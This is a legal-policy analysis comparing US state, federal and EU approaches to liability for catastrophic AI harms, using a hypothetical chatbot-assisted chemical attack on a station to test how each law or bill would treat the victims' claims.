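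When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he objected mainly that it regulated models according to their size and cost, although a smaller specialised model might be just as dangerous. The three state laws enacted since then have the same weakness, because they apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 partly addressed this by also covering models likely to perform as well as one trained with that much computing power in 2024. The enacted laws have no such clause, so a developer that finds a more efficient way to train a dangerous model could avoid them.

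SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires much less. The largest developers have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but they decide how much risk is acceptable. They also have to publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about serious incidents.

New York moved in the same direction. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. BillTrack50, a website that follows legislation, lists that version's penalties as up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In 2026, legislators replaced it with a version modelled on SB 53. The maximum penalties are now $1 million and $3 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's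 *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the change also delayed enforcement until January 2027.

The statement of intent in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still says that safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. But that statement is not an enforceable duty, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that the act gives victims no right to sue.

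The deleted ban might have helped the commuter even though she could not have sued under it. It covered releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which is very close to what she would allege, so she could have cited a breach as evidence of negligence. Under the amended act, she could show only that the developer failed to publish something, failed to report an incident, or broke its own plan.

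### Illinois adds audits

Illinois went a little further with SB 315. From January 2028, it requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it is complying with the law and with its own plan. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House then passed it 110 to 0, with support from both OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026 (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make very subjective judgements without national standards to guide them.

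The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines the CBRN risk as "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon. A chatbot that works out why a novice's attempt failed, as a specialist would, ought to meet that definition, while one that teaches him ordinary chemistry probably would not. The definition therefore roughly limits the risk to weapon-specific help, as a strict liability statute might need to do, although no court has had to apply it in a damages case.

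If the developer in the station case had broken its own safety plan, the Illinois attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. If the victims' losses came to $100 million, the maximum penalty would equal 1% of them, and the money would go into a state fund, not to the victims. Legislators amended the bill to clarify that it creates no private right to sue, but it preserves every remedy that people already have, so the commuter could still bring a negligence claim.

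The audits might help the commuter with that claim. The developer has to publish a redacted version of each auditor's report, including a description of any important departures from the developer's plan. She could not learn from the reports whether the plan itself was good enough, because the developer writes it.

### A shield for catastrophic harm

In the same session, Illinois senators considered a bill that would have done nearly the opposite of what Arnold proposed. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would have excused a developer from liability for critical harms unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill listed CBRN attacks first among those harms.

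To qualify for protection, the developer would have had to publish a safety protocol and a report on the model's risks, and to follow the protocol, but only until the model's release. The protocol was supposed to describe how the developer would monitor the model for critical harm after release, yet a developer that neglected this monitoring could have kept its protection. In the station case, the developer could have ignored weeks of alarming questions and still owed nothing, unless a court found it reckless, which usually means consciously disregarding a known danger.

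The threshold would also have given both sides strange incentives. The bill protected developers only if at least 100 people died or suffered serious injury, or if property damage reached $1 billion, and it did not define serious injury. If 90 of the 200 people hurt in the station had plainly serious injuries and another 30 had borderline ones, the developer would want to prove that the borderline injuries were serious, because it would then owe nothing for carelessness, and the victims would have to argue that their injuries were minor.

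OpenAI supported the bill, and PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) describes this as a notable change for a company that had mostly opposed restrictive bills. In the statement reported in CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*, OpenAI emphasised transparency and the need for consistent rules across states, but did not directly defend the shield. A supporter could argue that a company can insure itself against ordinary accidents but not against a catastrophe, so a limit on liability stops one mistake from destroying it. But SB 3444 would have protected a developer with $100 billion in cash from a claim for $100 million, which it could easily pay. The nuclear industry's limit, by contrast, applies only after the operators have paid billions of dollars.

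Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." This was an exaggeration, because ordinary law would still have applied to reckless developers and smaller accidents. But the complaint was fair in substance, because the bill would have released careless developers from liability only when they had done the most damage.

Anthropic instead testified for SB 3261, which would have required independent audits of safety and child protection plans and reports of serious incidents. The bill also covered large chatbot providers, not just frontier model developers, according to the official summary, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026). Neither SB 3261 nor the shield bill passed. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the official history of the shield bill, records no vote by the full Senate and shows that the bill went back to the Assignments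 Committee on 22 May 2026. SB 3261 went back the same day, according to the General Assembly's *Senate Assignments*. Either bill could in principle return before the current legislature ends in January 2027, but SB 315, whose Senate sponsor had also introduced SB 3261, has already written audits into law without a shield.

### Strict liability by size of harm

The ARCH Act would declare the development, training and release of a frontier model abnormally dangerous, so judges would not have to apply the tests in the restatements. Its text does not mention CBRN weapons, but Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a two-page summary of the bill, gives help with a bioweapon as an example of what the bill should cover.

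The size of the harm can matter more than the developer's conduct under these rules. The next table assumes that an attack in Illinois depended on the model's help, that the developer was not reckless and had published the documents SB 3444 required, and that the developer cannot use the attacker's crime as a defence. It also assumes that the attack killed nobody and did not disrupt critical infrastructure, and that the developer's models injured nobody else that year.

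| Attack and developer | SB 3444 | ARCH Act | Strict liability for CBRN harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 serious injuries, careless developer | Victims can win by proving negligence | Victims can win by proving negligence | Victims win |
| 60 serious injuries, careful developer | Victims lose | Victims lose | Victims win |
| 200 serious injuries, careless developer | Victims lose | Victims can win by proving negligence | Victims win |
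| 600 serious injuries, careless developer | Victims lose | Victims win | Victims win |
| 600 serious injuries, careful developer | Victims lose | Victims win | Victims win |

The commuter might still meet the ARCH Act's threshold. The bill counts victims over twelve months, so 300 more people with substantial injuries from other incidents would bring the total to 500. She could also argue that closing the station had significantly disrupted critical infrastructure, a criterion with no minimum number of victims. That argument would be weak for a small suburban station but much stronger for the main station in a large city.

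The bill is less clear about criminal misuse than its purpose requires. It would bar developers from arguing that a model acted autonomously or unexpectedly, but it does not rule out the defence that somebody used the model to commit a crime. It leaves that defence to each state's common law, though a court that considered the bill's purpose might well reject it.

The bill makes developers of open-weight models strictly liable for five years after release, including for harm from altered versions, but only if the harm was reasonably foreseeable. That condition would reopen the dispute over foreseeability that the fertiliser companies won. The five-year limit makes some sense because other models will probably have caught up by then, but it could leave victims with no strict liability claim if an attacker prepares slowly.

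Businesses that merely use a frontier model would not be strictly liable under the act, so the firm behind a study app would be liable only if it had been negligent or had sold a defective product. The act would also exempt universities and models built for a single well-defined task. These exemptions would probably put many biological design tools outside the act.

The bill adopts Arnold's recommendation on indemnification clauses and applies it broadly. It would void any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to cover a frontier developer's losses under the act. Read literally, this would void the developer's liability insurance, because an insurer promises to cover those losses. The drafters were worried about pressure on small business customers, so they presumably did not intend this. An exception for insurers would fix it.

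The Future of Life Institute's companion model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would help the commuter even if she was the only person hurt. She would have to prove that the model was defective, but the court would have to consider how well its safeguards resisted foreseeable attempts to bypass them. A developer could not avoid liability by blaming a user who removed the safeguards if it should have known that releasing the weights would make this possible. The developer would also have to keep records for six years, including logs of the model's behaviour, and a court could assume that missing records were unfavourable to it. For a CBRN attack with 200 victims, this bill might be more useful than the ARCH Act.

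### Proposals in Congress

Federal proposals in autumn 2026 relied mainly on safety duties and government powers to stop dangerous models. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bill would also let the government block the release of some models, though companies could challenge the decision in court. Cruz said the talks concerned catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. The senators had not published a text by mid-September.

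The Senate negotiators call their rule a duty of care, a term from negligence law, so a developer that took enough care would have complied even if an attack followed. The draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, it might prevent a state from passing a CBRN liability statute, and Congress could then weaken the strict liability proposal without voting on it.

Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular reviews by outside evaluators. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model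 escaping its developer's control. This list leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the state laws cover, so the government could not use this power to stop a model that was about to help with a large gas attack.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, only the Commerce Department could act under the bill, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. These powers are meant to prevent a disaster and would not compensate anyone after one. An Anthropic spokesperson described the bill's contents as "sensible policies" that Congress should adopt. In early November, Baker Botts described the text as an early, private draft that would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. That list does not include state liability statutes, but the final wording would matter a great deal to anyone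 who wanted to pass one.

Senators Hawley and Murphy introduced a bill on liability for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The trade publication MeriTalk reports that the bill would make people who knowingly run an agent liable for hacking damage that it recklessly causes. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to install reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations.

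The part of that bill that covers developers is a negligence rule with criminal penalties. It could apply to a developer that omitted reasonable safeguards if its AI agent hacked a chemical plant and released gas over a town. Oddly, it would not apply if the same developer's chatbot helped a man make the gas himself, as in the station case. Hawley wants the law to treat agents as products, which might eventually help victims of both attacks, but they would still have to show a defect under product law.

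*House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that a House Democrat released draft legislation on 7 October 2026 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. A legislature can make suing easier without imposing strict liability, for instance by declaring models to be products or by shifting the burden of proof. On the same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee announced a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks. MeriTalk notes that these plans would have to overcome opposition from President Trump, who has repeatedly rejected additional AI regulation.

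### Europe's defect rule

The EU considered two approaches to AI liability and dropped one, the AI Liability Directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022. The directive would have kept liability based on fault but made fault cases easier to win. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a developer's carelessness had caused what its system did. Victims would still have had to show that the system's output caused their injuries. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

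The surviving law, Directive 2024/2853, updates the EU's product liability rules and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, so models already on sale by then remain under the older rules. National courts will apply it through each country's legislation.

If the station attack happened in Germany with a new model, the commuter would have to show that the model lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, but not that the developer had been careless. As in California, the two sides would argue about how reliable people expect a chatbot's refusals to be. The developer might add that the directive's rules are not meant to cover mere information, such as the contents of an e-book, so the commuter would again do best to focus on the failure of the safeguards.

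The directive is more favorable to the claimant than American law in two respects. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the developer's liability, which makes it harder for the developer to put the whole blame on the attacker. And if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely.

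The developer still has a defence that a CBRN strict liability statute would remove. It can usually avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control, though the directive lets member states restrict this defence. The defence does not cover a gap in a filter that more testing would have revealed. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research may therefore be exempt, but a company that releases open weights to promote its paid services would find it harder to claim the exemption.
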